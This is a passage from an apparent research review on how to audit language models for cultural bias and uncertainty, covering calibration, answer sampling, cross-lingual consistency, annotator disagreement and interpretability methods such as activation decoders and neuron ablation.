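*Beyond Calibration* also measured whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which the MSQA confidence test did not. It used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect signal scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. On the local questions, GPT-5.4 scored 0.521 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.558, so checking the least confident answers first would have been little better at finding errors than checking in random order.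 Difficulty explains these scores less easily than it explains a high ECE, because a model can fail most of a hard test and still be less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

This is the strongest evidence that stated confidence fails specifically on local knowledge. It covers two models and one region. Both models gave their confidence before seeing their own answers, so it doesn't show whether confidence would work better afterward.

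### Exams on which confidence tracks errors

Results were much more encouraging on Brazilian university entrance exams. In *Alvorada-Bench*, Godoy (2025) gave 20 models 4,515 multiple-choice questions from five exams and asked them to rate their certainty from 0 to 10. Models were right more than 90% of the time when they reported the most certainty, and accuracy fell steadily as reported certainty fell. Godoy concludes that human reviewers could use these ratings to decide which answers to check.

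That may be true for the exam as a whole, but few of the mistakes were cultural. Average accuracy was 93.9% in the human sciences, which include history and geography, and 62.7% in mathematics. At those rates, a typical model would make about 78 mistakes on the 1,275 human sciences questions and 283 on the 759 mathematics questions. Godoy does not report calibration by subject. The ratings could therefore work well overall because they flag hard calculations, even if they don't flag mistakes about Brazilian history. The exams are also public, so many of the questions and answers may have been in the models' training data.

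Difficulty alone could explain much of the contrast with *KoSimpleQA*. Suppose a model claims 92% confidence on every question. Its ECE would be 0.11 at 81% accuracy, the average on the Brazilian exams, and 0.60 at 31.6%, the Naver model's accuracy on Korean facts. Its confidence would be the same on both tests and would not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones on either.

Question format also matters, because a model taking a multiple-choice exam can rule out implausible options or recognize the right one without being able to produce it, while an open question about a gong requires it to supply the number. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) also used multiple choice, with 200 questions in English. Two leading models judged their own accuracy better than the human tester did, but *ConfidenceBench* warns that this may not hold in other languages and cultural contexts. It also found that newer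 models are not always better calibrated.

How a tester asks for confidence has a smaller but measurable effect. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), switching between equivalent prompts moved 4% to 9% of answers across an 80% confidence threshold. An auditor who reviewed only answers below that threshold would get a somewhat different list with each wording. This effect is far too small to explain the difference between the Brazilian and Korean results, and the MSQA prompt explicitly warned against overconfidence but did not prevent it.

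### What repeated answers might add

A model's stated confidence and the spread of its answers to a repeated question are different measurements. It can give two different answers to the same question a minute apart and report 95% confidence in each. If a model's answers vary when it lacks cultural knowledge, repeated sampling could reveal uncertainty that its stated confidence doesn't reflect.

Chen and colleagues sampled up to 32 answers per question and reported two scores. The best-case score counts a question as correct if any answer is right, and the worst-case score counts it as wrong if any answer is wrong. The difference between the scores, which is the share of questions that a model answered correctly only some of the time, was large. This suggests that a model's knowledge is often unstable even when a single answer sounds confident.

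But these scores can't show whether sampling would catch the mistakes. Suppose a model answers the gong question wrongly all 32 times. Sampling would show no uncertainty if the model gave the same wrong number every time, but would be an excellent warning if it gave ten different numbers. Both scores would be zero in either case. A model that was right 31 times out of 32 would add to the gap, even though its usual answer was correct. Chen and colleagues did not test, question by question, whether less agreement meant more mistakes, though they already have the samples to do so.

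Tests on other subjects show why the missing analysis matters. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that drew 15 answers per question, grouped those with the same meaning, and computed the entropy across the groups. Entropy detected mistakes well when the wrong answers varied, with an AUROC of 0.88. When all 15 answers repeated the same mistake, the entropy was zero and the AUROC fell to 0.46, slightly worse than chance. Larger models made these repeated mistakes at least as often as smaller ones.

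*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* found the same problem with ordinary trivia. It compared each model's answer with three more samples. All three repeated the mistake in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet's eight. These numbers are small, but agreement between samples was also the weakest confidence signal tested for both models.

Other comparisons are more favorable to sampling. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) found that combining several samples usually gave a better estimate on open-ended questions than asking for confidence once. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that stated confidence beat agreement between answers when both used the same number of samples, up to the maximum of eight. These results are compatible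 because stated confidence also improves when it is averaged over several samples. Outside mathematics, most of that improvement came within about five samples, so an auditor who can ask each question five times should record both the answers and the stated confidence.

Samples can also agree because of the order in which a test lists its options. When Ding rearranged the options in the difficult science questions described earlier, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer fell from 50% to 29%, although with only 48 questions the estimates are imprecise. The most common answer kept the same content in only 35% of cases, so some of the model's apparent certainty was a bias toward a position on the list. A tester who samples a multiple-choice question about culture should shuffle the options each time.

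Models' answers may be less stable on cultural questions when the input changes. For *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026), Wei, Liao and colleagues played 400 multiple-choice questions to nine models that accept speech. They varied the speaker's language, accent and gender and reversed the order of the options, which gave up to 28 versions of each question. With the models' randomness turned off, they computed entropy from how the answers changed between versions. They report entropy separately for each of the four kinds of change for five models, and it was higher on culturally sensitive questions in 17 of those 20 comparisons.

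The differences were small. The largest concerned the order of the options and was 0.542 versus 0.459 on a scale from 0 to 1. An auditor could not use a gap that small to pick out the cultural questions from a mixed list. The study also doesn't show that the unstable answers were the wrong ones. Its questions come from MMLU, an English exam collection that Chen and colleagues call Western-centric, so a question can be culturally sensitive without concerning a culture the model knows poorly. A study of mythology, covered in a later section, may offer better support for sampling because it found that wrong answers vary across paraphrases.

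### Questions that leave out the country

The test questions on local customs and Korean facts are explicit about their subject, but many everyday questions leave part of it unstated, such as the one about unemployment insurance from a user in Germany. To study this difference, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, wrote 539 general-knowledge questions in three versions. One version has a single right answer, another accepts any of several answers, and the third omits a detail needed to answer it properly.

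They tested 16 uncertainty measures on five models by discarding the least certain answers and checking how much the remaining ones improved. A score of 1 means that the measure discarded answers as well as possible, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. The average scores for two of the measures were:

| Measure | Single answer | Several acceptable answers | Single-answer and incomplete questions mixed |
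|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |
| Entropy of answers grouped by meaning | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |

When questions were incomplete, the models almost never asked for the missing detail. They chose one interpretation and answered consistently, so they looked more certain than when they answered complete questions wrongly. If the same is true of cultural questions, an auditor who checked the most uncertain answers first would find a wrong number of gong strokes before an American answer to the German user. When questions had several acceptable answers, the models looked uncertain even when they were right.

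Results varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. For Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 14B, stated confidence was the best of the 16 measures on the mixture that included incomplete questions. Asking these two models how sure they are might therefore sometimes reveal that a question lacks a detail such as the user's country, even though they answer as if they had it.

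## Uncertainty on questions of values and taste

A wrong number of gong strokes is a mistake wherever the user lives, but there is no answer key for whether the young woman in Lagos should marry against her parents' wishes, so calibration has no direct meaning for that question. A tester needs something else to compare the spread of a model's answers with, and the obvious choice is the variation in people's answers.

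### Comparing a model's answers with people's

Researchers often make an answer key anyway, by polling many people and treating the majority's answer as correct. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan et al., 2022) shows why this fails. Suppose 70% of Nigerians would tell the woman in Lagos to follow her parents' wishes and 30% would tell her to marry. A model that gave the two answers those probabilities would reflect Nigerian opinion perfectly. Its preferred answer matches the majority's, so its accuracy is 100%, but its confidence is only 70%, which gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.30. To reduce the error to zero, the model would have to give the majority's answer a probability of 100%, as if all Nigerians agreed.

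The same thing happened with real sentence pairs, each judged by 100 people. A perfect copy of the human votes had an ECE of 0.25, worse than an ordinary classifier's 0.14.

Baan and colleagues propose comparing the two sets of probabilities directly. Their strictest measure is the total variation distance:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k} |p_k - q_k|$$

Here $p_k$ is the model's probability for answer $k$ and $q_k$ is the share of people who chose it. The distance is the share of the model's answers that would have to change to match people's, from 0 to 1. With the invented Nigerian figures, four models would compare as follows:

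| Model's advice | Entropy (bits) | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|
| 70% parents, 30% marry | 0.88 | 0 |
| 30% parents, 70% marry | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Always parents | 0 | 0.30 |
| Always marry | 0 | 0.70 |

The first two models have the same entropy, even though the second reverses public opinion. The third always gives the same answer, but it is still closer to public opinion than the second.

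This comparison makes sense only when a question has no right answer. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) criticizes Baan and colleagues for overlooking this distinction. If 70% of people say that Nigeria's capital is Abuja and 30% say Lagos, a good model should be nearly certain of Abuja. Even on questions of value, matching people's answers may not be the goal. A woman who describes her situation in detail wants advice that fits it, and a chatbot that chose its answer at random, weighted by how common each opinion is, would serve her badly. The distance shows whether a model's answers differ from a population's, but a person still has to decide which population matters and whether the model should match it.

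### How much of people's variety survives

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) makes a simpler comparison between models and the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. Each model read a 60-word description of a real respondent, including nationality, religion and general outlook, and predicted that person's answer to a survey question. Ziaei then divided the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of the real answers. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers varied as much as the respondents' did.

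An early version of Llama 3.1 70B, trained only to predict text, had a ratio of 1.22. After the first stage of training to follow instructions, the ratio fell to 0.59, while accuracy rose by less than one percentage point. Further training on survey answers produced the most accurate model in the study, with an accuracy of 57.9% and an overall ratio of 0.50. Its ratio for Nigeria was 0.11, compared with 0.70 to 0.87 for the Western, rich and democratic countries in the sample. A tester who saw the nearly identical answers for Nigeria might conclude that the model was sure about the country, or that Nigerians think alike.

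Increasing the randomness did not help. Sampling from the model's full output probabilities, instead of using no randomness, changed 3.7% of its answers and moved the ratio from 0.50 to 0.51.

Some narrowing is inevitable because a short description leaves out most of what makes people answer differently, so the best guesses vary less than people's actual answers. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) found the same narrowing in conventional statistical models. Short descriptions don't easily explain the drop from 1.22 to 0.59, because both versions of Llama read the same ones. But the early version also made larger errors, so part of the variety lost between versions was probably noise.

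A model can also match people's answers to each question separately without matching how people combine those answers. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) found that models' answers to different questions were more consistent with one another than people's are. A person may be traditional about marriage but liberal about religion, and the models produced too few such combinations.

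### Fourteen countries with one answer

In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) put 864 questions from two opinion surveys to 26 models and compared the answers with 1.53 million human responses from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They asked in three ways: for the model's own answer, for its answer if it imagined being, say, Iraqi, and for how an average Iraqi would respond. They asked everything in English and again in Arabic, Persian or Turkish.

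In Arabic, the models gave identical answers for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 66.5% of questions, compared with 46.5% in English. A model that picks a whole number on a short scale can't express small differences between countries, so some identical answers are expected in both languages. This doesn't explain why there are more in Arabic. The survey responses themselves differ considerably between, for example, the Gulf states and the Maghreb.

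An auditor could easily mistake this uniformity for confidence. Suppose the auditor asks in Arabic about Iraq, Sudan and Morocco and gets a 3 each time. The model has mostly ignored the name of the country, but because the entropy across the three answers is zero, it appears to have a settled view that holds however the question is worded.

Uncertainty within each answer changed in the opposite direction. For the large middle group of questions, neither harmless nor especially sensitive, average entropy rose from 0.82 bits in English to 1.05 in the local languages when the models described an average citizen. A tester would therefore have found more uncertainty by measuring it within each answer, but less by comparing countries. The rise in entropy gives no sign that the answers for different countries have merged, and it may only reflect the models' weaker command of the local languages.

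Zahraei and colleagues also picked out 29 questions on subjects that safety training often targets, including homosexuality and domestic violence. Models trained to follow instructions refused 23.9% of these, compared with 12.4% of harmless questions. When a model refused, the researchers looked at the probabilities it had assigned to the permitted answers. On a scale where 1 matches a country's average response, these scored 0.718, while the answers that models gave freely scored 0.690. Zahraei and colleagues call this an "alignment veto", meaning that training stops the model from giving an answer even though its probabilities match local opinion fairly closely.

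The difference is small, and it disappeared on a broader set of 222 sensitive questions, although other measures still favored the withheld answers there. Stronger support comes from following OLMo 32B through three successive stages of training. Its refusals on the 29 questions rose from 9% to 19% to 36%, and the answers it did give became no less accurate. But the study attributes the identical answers in Arabic to internal features rather than safety training. These features respond much more strongly to Arabic script than to any country. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, disabling refusals widened one model's range of answers and narrowed another's, so safety training has no single predictable effect on variety either.

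Refusal rates are therefore a poor guide for auditors trying to find the countries whose values a model represents least accurately. The models answered the sensitive questions most accurately for Palestine, which also had the highest refusal rate of the 16 countries, at 35%.

### Measuring entropy over the wrong thing

The DiSCo study of everyday choices shows that a tester can also compute entropy correctly and learn nothing from it. One question in the study is what people usually have for breakfast, and the options are eggs (United States), porridge (West Java), soy milk (China) and toast (Britain). In one condition, Arora and colleagues added a short fact about each option, for example that porridge is common in West Java, and repeated the question with the facts in four different orders. They also rotated the options among the letters A to D.

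Five of the six models chose the same culture under all four orders of the facts in 57% to 69% of cases. Random choices would do so in about 1.6% of cases, because the second, third and fourth choices would each have a one-in-four chance of matching the first. Taken alone, entropy over the letters suggests that the models had no preference, because it was close to its maximum, at 0.92 to 1.00 on a scale where 1 is an even split.

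Both results are possible because the letters have no meaning of their own. A model that always chooses toast will choose A, B, C and D once each as toast moves down the list, so the entropy of its letter choices is 1.00 even though the entropy of its breakfast choices is 0.

Counting cultures instead of letters is an improvement unless the tester pools the whole test. With no cultural information in the prompt, the models' average shares ranged from 18% for Britain to 3% each for Ethiopia and northern Nigeria. The entropy of all 12 shares is about 3.37 bits out of a possible 3.58, or 94% of the maximum. The shares themselves are far more informative, because the entropy looks almost even although Britain's share is six times Ethiopia's.

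Choosing the same breakfast consistently is not in itself a sign of bias. A model with no overall cultural tilt could be just as consistent, choosing toast on this question and the Ethiopian option on the next. A tilt appears only when the tester adds up stable choices over many questions. GPT-5.4 Nano, the sixth model, kept to one culture in only 36% of cases, partly because the order of the facts affected its choices. It chose the option whose fact came first 42% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

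The added facts hardly changed the overall shares, which makes missing knowledge a less likely reason for the British and American lead. However, the models probably already knew some of these facts, such as that the British eat toast. Arora and colleagues also had to decide what an unbiased result would be, and chose an equal share for each of the 12 cultures. If shares were based on population instead, China's would be far larger than Britain's.

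### Asking the same question in several languages

Translation offers another way to look for variation. An auditor asks a question in eight languages and checks whether the answers agree, without having to suspect any particular bias. The difficulty is in reading the result, because an answer sometimes ought to change. Consider someone who asks a chatbot about unemployment insurance in Turkish and again in English:

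| User's country | Answers in the two languages | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Stated (Germany) | Different countries' rules | Bias, because the language overrides what the user said |
| Stated (Germany) | German rules both times | No sign of bias |
| Stated (Germany) | American rules both times | Bias that the comparison misses |
| Not stated | Different countries' rules | A guess about where the user lives |
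| Not stated | The same country's rules | One country's default applied to everyone |

Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026), in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, studied whether models answer users of a stated nationality consistently across languages. In their example, a model tells a British user about Shakespeare when asked in English but about Cervantes when asked in Spanish. They asked three open models multiple-choice questions about everyday life in eight languages and scored the agreement between languages, with 0 as chance and 1 as complete agreement. With no nationality in the prompt, the models scored 0.31, 0.41 and 0.58. Telling them which country they were answering for raised the average scores only to 0.32, 0.42 and 0.62, although it should have settled most of the questions.

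Resck and colleagues stress that a model's answers can agree across languages without respecting the user's identity. For example, a model could give a Mexican user the American answer in all eight languages. They also trained each model toward the answer it had given in the most languages, which raised agreement by 0.07 to 0.10 and, they report, largely preserved its ability to follow a stated nationality. An auditor should be careful with a model trained this way, because the training reduces the disagreement that the test relies on, and the most common answer may be a default shared across languages.

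When a user's country is unknown, their language is a more reliable clue in some cases than in others. Someone writing in Korean probably lives in Korea, but a question in Spanish could come from any of about 20 countries. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) found that models use this clue even when the user hasn't asked for local advice. They wrote 20 questions without cultural references, on subjects such as health and business, asked five models each question in six languages, and translated the answers into English. An AI judge then matched most of the answers to the culture of the original language. The judge was choosing among six named cultures, so the result may overstate how distinctive the answers were.

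Any change to a prompt can alter a model's answers, so Jain and Chopra also added random strings of characters to factual questions about different cultures as a check. Accuracy varied much less from one string to another than from one language to another. An auditor needs a baseline like this before treating a difference between languages as meaningful.

Changing the language of a prompt can also expose a model's weakness in that language. In *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026), GPT-5.2's accuracy at judging the values in a text differed by 26 percentage points between its best and worst languages. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put questions from Swiss national votes to models in the country's four languages. A model from the French company Mistral voted yes 17% of the time in German and 82% in Romansh, which very few people speak. A gap this large is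 more likely due to the model's poor grasp of Romansh than to political differences between Switzerland's language regions, though they do sometimes vote differently. The model also refused 42% of the Romansh questions, so the 82% is based on about 28 answers.

GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes. This consistency is probably right for Swiss citizens, since each proposal is the same in every language, but it doesn't show that the answers were politically neutral. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) compared the values that models expressed in English and in Chinese, and treated moderate differences as normal. It described the many cases with no significant difference as more concerning, because they could mean that a model applies one cultural profile to everybody.

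Another comparison helps separate a wrong guess about the user's country from missing knowledge. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how much better a model does when the prompt names the culture than when only the language implies it. If the answer becomes right once the user mentions Germany, the model had the knowledge but guessed the wrong country. If the answer stays wrong, the cause could be missing knowledge or a preference that the user's location doesn't change.

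People don't fully agree on when an AI system's answers should differ between languages. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) asked professionals in several fields whether a chatbot should give the same medical answer in every language or adjust it. Models asked to answer as doctors or language-technology researchers favored consistency more often than real doctors and researchers did. An auditor who let a model decide which differences were acceptable would therefore apply a stricter rule than many professionals want.

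### Disagreement among the people who label training data

Human disagreement also matters earlier, when developers pay people to label text as offensive or safe and then train models on the labels. Developers usually reduce several people's labels to one. Imagine that 24 people rate a comment, three from each of eight regions. The three from one region find it extremely offensive, and the other 21 see nothing wrong with it. The majority label is "not offensive", and a model trained on many such labels will learn to predict them with confidence. The training data no longer contain the individual ratings, which would have shown that the label depends on where the raters live.

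Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) kept the individual ratings in *D3CODE*. They recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate about 4,500 English comments from the internet, and at least three people from each of eight regions rated each comment. Ratings from China, Brazil and Egypt differed significantly from the rest, and people's moral values accounted for part of the variation. People would probably disagree less about typical comments, because the researchers chose half of the comments in the study for being likely to cause disagreement. But all the raters were fluent in English, which may have hidden larger differences between the countries.

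Participants could also say that they did not understand a comment. People in North America, Western Europe and Oceania did so about 6% of the time, and people in sub-Saharan Africa and the region around China about 2%. It seems unlikely that the second group understood English internet comments that much better, so they may have been less willing to admit confusion. If so, people's stated doubt is no more comparable across cultures than a model's.

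Much of the disagreement between raters has nothing to do with culture. *DICES Dataset* (2023), a collection of more than 2.5 million safety ratings of 1,340 chatbot conversations, warns that sincere differences of belief are hard to tell from carelessness or a badly designed task. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) addressed this in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* with a model that gives each rater a personal level of strictness and each item a baseline level of harm. They then tested whether knowing the rater's cultural zone improved the model's predictions. It did in six of eight datasets, even after they accounted for characteristics such as age and gender.

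Culture explained only about 5% of the differences in how strict raters were, on average, but its effect on particular items was larger. Saakyan and colleagues estimate that developers who ignored culture would label about 10% of items "safe" even though people from at least one cultural group consider them unsafe. Language models were unreliable substitutes for raters from different cultures, but models trained on the ratings could help find items on which cultures disagree. A developer could send those items to a wider range of people before choosing a label.

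Sorting items by disagreement can also show which subjects divide people within a culture. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), annotators rated chatbot answers to Arabic prompts from 1 to 5 for cultural appropriateness. Of the 50 answers with the most disagreement, 14 concerned politics or sect and 10 concerned religion, and some received every rating from 1 to 5. A single "Arab" label for those answers would hide this disagreement.

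*The Ghost Annotator* (2026) uses a model's uncertainty to work out which human raters the model most resembles when judging offensiveness. One small Llama model was closest to men aged 30 to 50 from India and its neighbors, and a small Qwen model was closest to young men from Arab countries. An auditor who assumed that every model judges offensiveness like an American would have missed both results. However, these are very small models, and the method covers only groups with enough raters in the data.

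All of this depends on records that few people have. Users of a closed chatbot can't see its training labels, and Saakyan and colleagues found only eight safety datasets that report both their raters' demographics and where the raters come from. In one of the eight, 97% of the raters came from a single cultural zone, so an assumption those raters share would show up in the labels as agreement.

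## Tracing culture inside language models

Training labels are usually private, but researchers can download many models and read their activations. Kruspe left such methods out of her proposal, but they could help an auditor who has this access. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, often 30 to 60, and each layer updates the activations it receives. The output shows only the end of this process. If a model draws on knowledge of the wrong country in an earlier layer, its activations might reveal this even when the final answer is correct.

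### Turning activations into sentences

The most open-ended method comes from *CulTrace* (Yu, Arora and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026). Like the activation oracles in AuditBench, its decoder is a second language model trained to describe activations in words. The decoder learns from examples that pair a model's activations with a question about them and the correct answer. Because activations differ between layers, the researchers trained a separate decoder for every layer of three small models: Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Gemma 3 4B.

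They then gave each model questions such as what school cafeterias commonly serve in Ethiopia, followed by an instruction to answer with a single term and explain why. They recorded the activations at the instruction but not at the question, because a decoder that received the question could work out its own answer. They then inserted the activations from one layer into the decoder's input and asked, in plain English, what the assistant was thinking about. Repeating this for every layer gives a series of short descriptions.

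One series of the decoder's descriptions came from Llama's answer to a question about snacks in South Korean shopping malls. The earliest are irrelevant remarks about infinity and time. By layer 8 the descriptions mention the cultural significance of a snack, and from layer 10 to layer 14 they are about snacks in Japan. Korean fried chicken appears at layer 18, and hotteok, the filled pancake that Llama gave as its final answer, appears at layer 22.

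Yu and colleagues recorded the layer at which the correct culture first appeared. These are the averages for six of the ten countries in their main test:

| Country in the question | Llama 8B (32 layers) | Ministral 8B (36 layers) | Gemma 4B (34 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 12.8 | 13.7 | 17.8 |
| United States | 13.2 | 13.8 | 14.4 |
| Spain | 13.9 | 18.7 | 18.4 |
| Ethiopia | 17.9 | 21.4 | 22.7 |
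| Azerbaijan | 18.4 | 22.6 | 24.3 |
| Algeria | 21.9 | 26.2 | 25.9 |

They conclude that the models take longer to settle on the right culture when it is less well represented in the training data. But the questions name the country, so the models don't have to work it out. The numbers measure how many layers pass before information about the country reaches the instruction in a form the decoder can put into words. If that information appears late, the cause could be a weakness in the decoder as well as in the model.

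The amount of text about a country can't be the whole explanation either. The researchers asked the decoder directly which culture was represented inside Llama. Averaged over all layers, its answers were correct 44% of the time for Ethiopia, 38% for the United States and 7% for Algeria, though there is surely far less text about Ethiopia than about the United States. For Algeria, the decoder's common mistakes included North Africa, France and Morocco, so it often came close without naming the country.

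### Why Japan?

When the decoder named the wrong culture for Llama, it most often named Japan, whichever of the ten countries the question was about. On a second set of questions, Japan was the most common mistake for nine of the ten countries. No question in either set was about Japan, and the researchers had not set out to test for it. The finding is therefore a good candidate for the kind of discovery Kruspe hoped for. A linear probe trained to choose among the ten countries could not have produced it, because Japan was not one of the options.

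The other two models had different defaults. Gemma's most common mistake was usually the United States, and Ministral's was usually the Inuit. The Maasai of East Africa were also among Gemma's top five mistakes for every country.

These last two results suggest that some of the defaults come from the decoder. Ministral seems unlikely to draw on Inuit culture to answer questions about daily life in Spain. The decoder is itself a language model with its own biases, and when prompted to name a culture from activations that contain little information about one, it may fall back on a stock example. The Inuit and the Maasai look like stock examples, and Japan could be another. The differences between the three models don't show where the defaults come from, because each model had its own set of decoders.

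Gemma's American default is also weaker than the word "default" suggests. If Gemma fell back on the United States for most questions, the decoder should have named it very often when the question was about the United States. It did so only 24% of the time, whereas it correctly named Ethiopia 34% of the time. Yu and colleagues rank the cultures that the decoder named incorrectly but do not report how often it named each one, so a "default" may be only the most common of many scattered mistakes.

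Their controls rule out one simple explanation, that the decoder produces cultural descriptions whatever it receives. They gave it random noise and activations from science questions, then compared its output with the model's written explanation of its answer. From about layer 6 onward, activations from cultural questions produced a closer match. In a printed example about controlling mosquitoes, the decoder described choosing the most suitable option and did not mention culture.

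But in these controls the researchers asked the decoder for the answer and the reason, not for a culture. A better test would insert noise or the mosquito question, ask which culture the assistant is thinking about, and count how often the decoder names Japan. If it named Japan as often as it does for questions about Ethiopia, the habit would come from the decoder. This comparison would serve the same purpose as the normal models in the tests with planted biases.

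Ordinary outputs offer some independent evidence of a tilt toward Japan. According to Yu and colleagues, a 2026 study by Fernandez de Landa and colleagues found that models tend to refer to Japan, the United States and India when a question names no culture. Japan is also the most widespread mistake across the decoders for the three models. It is among the top five wrong cultures in 58 of the 60 published lists, one for each combination of model, question set and country. A real tilt toward Japan therefore seems likely, but there is no such support for a tilt toward the Inuit or the Maasai.

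An auditor could have found that tilt without reading any activations, by asking ordinary questions and counting the countries in the answers. The decoder results add the claim that Japan plays a role even when the question names another country. This would matter to users only if answers were wrong more often when Japan appears in the decoded activations, which the researchers did not test. In the snack example, Llama still gave a Korean answer.

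### Recognizing a name and recalling it

Reading activations might also show that a model has learned something it fails to say. Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026), in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, argue that this explains most failures on less familiar mythologies. They took 27 roles from a standard index of folklore, such as the sun god or the household spirit, and listed a figure for each role in ten traditions, which gave 270 entries. They then tested 18 open models with up to 34 billion parameters:

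| Test | What the model receives | What counts as success | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A figure's name and role | A classifier can read the tradition from the activations | 0.79 |
| Selection | A tradition, a role and ten names | The model picks the right name | 0.67 |
| Generation | A tradition and a role | The model writes the right name | 0.26 |

Random guessing would score about 0.10 on the probe and selection tests. Chelombitko and colleagues conclude that the models represent culture well but lose it in the final step, which turns activations into words.

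However, the three tests require different knowledge. The probe gets the activations for a name such as Väinämöinen and has to identify it as Finnish. In the generation test, the model gets the word "Finnish" and has to recall Väinämöinen. Many people could do the first but not the second, and this wouldn't mean that they knew the answer but failed to express it. The selection test also shows the name, so the large drop from 0.67 to 0.26 occurs exactly when the name is no longer in the input.

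The spelling of a name also reveals a great deal. A simple classifier given only short sequences of letters from the names, without a language model, scored 0.60. Using the models' activations raised the score by 0.19 on average, but by almost nothing for the smallest Gemma model. The probe's score is also not an upper limit on the information a model contains, since selection was more accurate than the probe in five of the 18 models. One Gemma model scored 0.96 on selection and 0.69 on the probe.

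Some of the generation questions are much harder than their multiple-choice versions. For example, one role is a taboo against looking at a particular person or thing, and the expected Norse answer is Baldr. To generate the name, a model must guess which of many Norse stories the question refers to, whereas in the multiple-choice version it only has to pick out the Norse name from the list. The models almost never generated the expected figure for this role.

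The researchers ran two further tests to find where in the network the answer forms. In the first, called the logit lens, they applied the model's final output step to activations from earlier layers to see which word those activations favored. The correct name began to appear only in the last 12% of layers, and in most models it was the top choice for less than a quarter of the figures at every layer. In the second test, they swapped activations between questions about different traditions. The swap changed the model's preference between names most when made near the end of the network, typically about 89% of the way through.

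The swaps provide causal evidence, which a probe can't. But the last layers lead directly to the output, so changing them would alter almost any answer, and the study has no comparison with questions unrelated to culture. To show that the final step loses a name, a study would have to find the name in the activations of a model that then fails to write it. The logit lens results suggest that the activations often don't contain the name.

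Asking in two languages gives better evidence that models fail to produce names they have learned. Chelombitko and colleagues asked each question in five English wordings and five in a living language connected with the tradition, such as Finnish, Hindi or Modern Greek. A model that can name a figure in Finnish but not in English has clearly learned the name. Counting a figure as known when the model named it in most of the wordings in either language raised the average score from 0.26 to 0.34.

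Part of that gain comes from having ten attempts instead of five. For 12 models, the researchers also had results from ten English wordings. By the same kind of count, these models scored 0.23 with English alone and 0.28 with both languages, so changing the language recovered about five more figures in every hundred. This supports the claim that models store more information than they output, but the difference is far smaller than the gap between 0.79 and 0.26.

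### Do wrong answers turn into Zeus?

Chelombitko and colleagues also say that the models replace names from less familiar traditions with names from dominant ones. A model that did this would answer "Zeus" when asked for the Finnish sky god, probably regardless of how the question was worded. But when a model answered all five wordings of a question incorrectly in one language, its five answers began with the same word only 1.1% of the time. According to the study's own introduction, the wrong answers were mostly refusals, hedges, or other figures from the correct tradition.

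The selection test provides the best evidence of replacement. When models chose the wrong name for a Roman figure, they picked the Greek figure with the same role 49% of the time, compared with about 11% if their mistakes had been spread evenly. But Roman mythology borrowed heavily from Greek mythology, which makes these two traditions the easiest to confuse. The dataset lists the same name for both in at least four roles (Deucalion, Prometheus, Orpheus and Semele). Unless the researchers merged the duplicates, a model could choose "Orpheus" and be marked wrong only because it picked the Greek copy.

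Selection scores for the ten traditions don't rise with a tradition's dominance either. The models did best on Japanese figures (0.78) and worst on Finnish (0.58) and Roman ones (0.59). The study shows that the models confuse the Greek and Roman traditions and have poor recall elsewhere, but it doesn't show a general tendency to default to the best-known gods.

Because the wrong answers vary, uncertainty estimates should help detect them. An auditor with no answer key could reword each question several times and flag the ones where a model's answers differ. This would work much better here than in the tests described earlier, where models repeated the same mistake.

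However, the 1.1% figure probably overstates the variety. All five answers had to begin with the same word, so four answers of "Zeus" and one refusal would count as disagreement. The first word is also a crude guide to the name an answer gives. Under the main scoring rule, 19% of all answers were correct, but only 7% began with exactly the right name. So two answers could start with different words and still give the same wrong name. The models' answers are public, so someone could compare the names directly and check whether agreement separates right answers from wrong ones.

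### Switching off culture neurons

To test what a model uses, and not only what it contains, Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, switched parts of it off. They worked with neurons, the individual numbers that make up a layer's activations. A model has millions of them, so testing each one separately would take too long. The researchers estimated each neuron's importance with a score:

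$$s = n \times \frac{\partial P(y \mid x)}{\partial n}$$

Here $n$ is the neuron's value and $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to question $x$. Suppose a neuron has a value of 2, and raising it by 1 would raise the probability of the correct answer by about 0.01. Its score is $2 \times 0.01 = 0.02$, so setting the neuron to zero should make the correct answer about 2 percentage points less likely.

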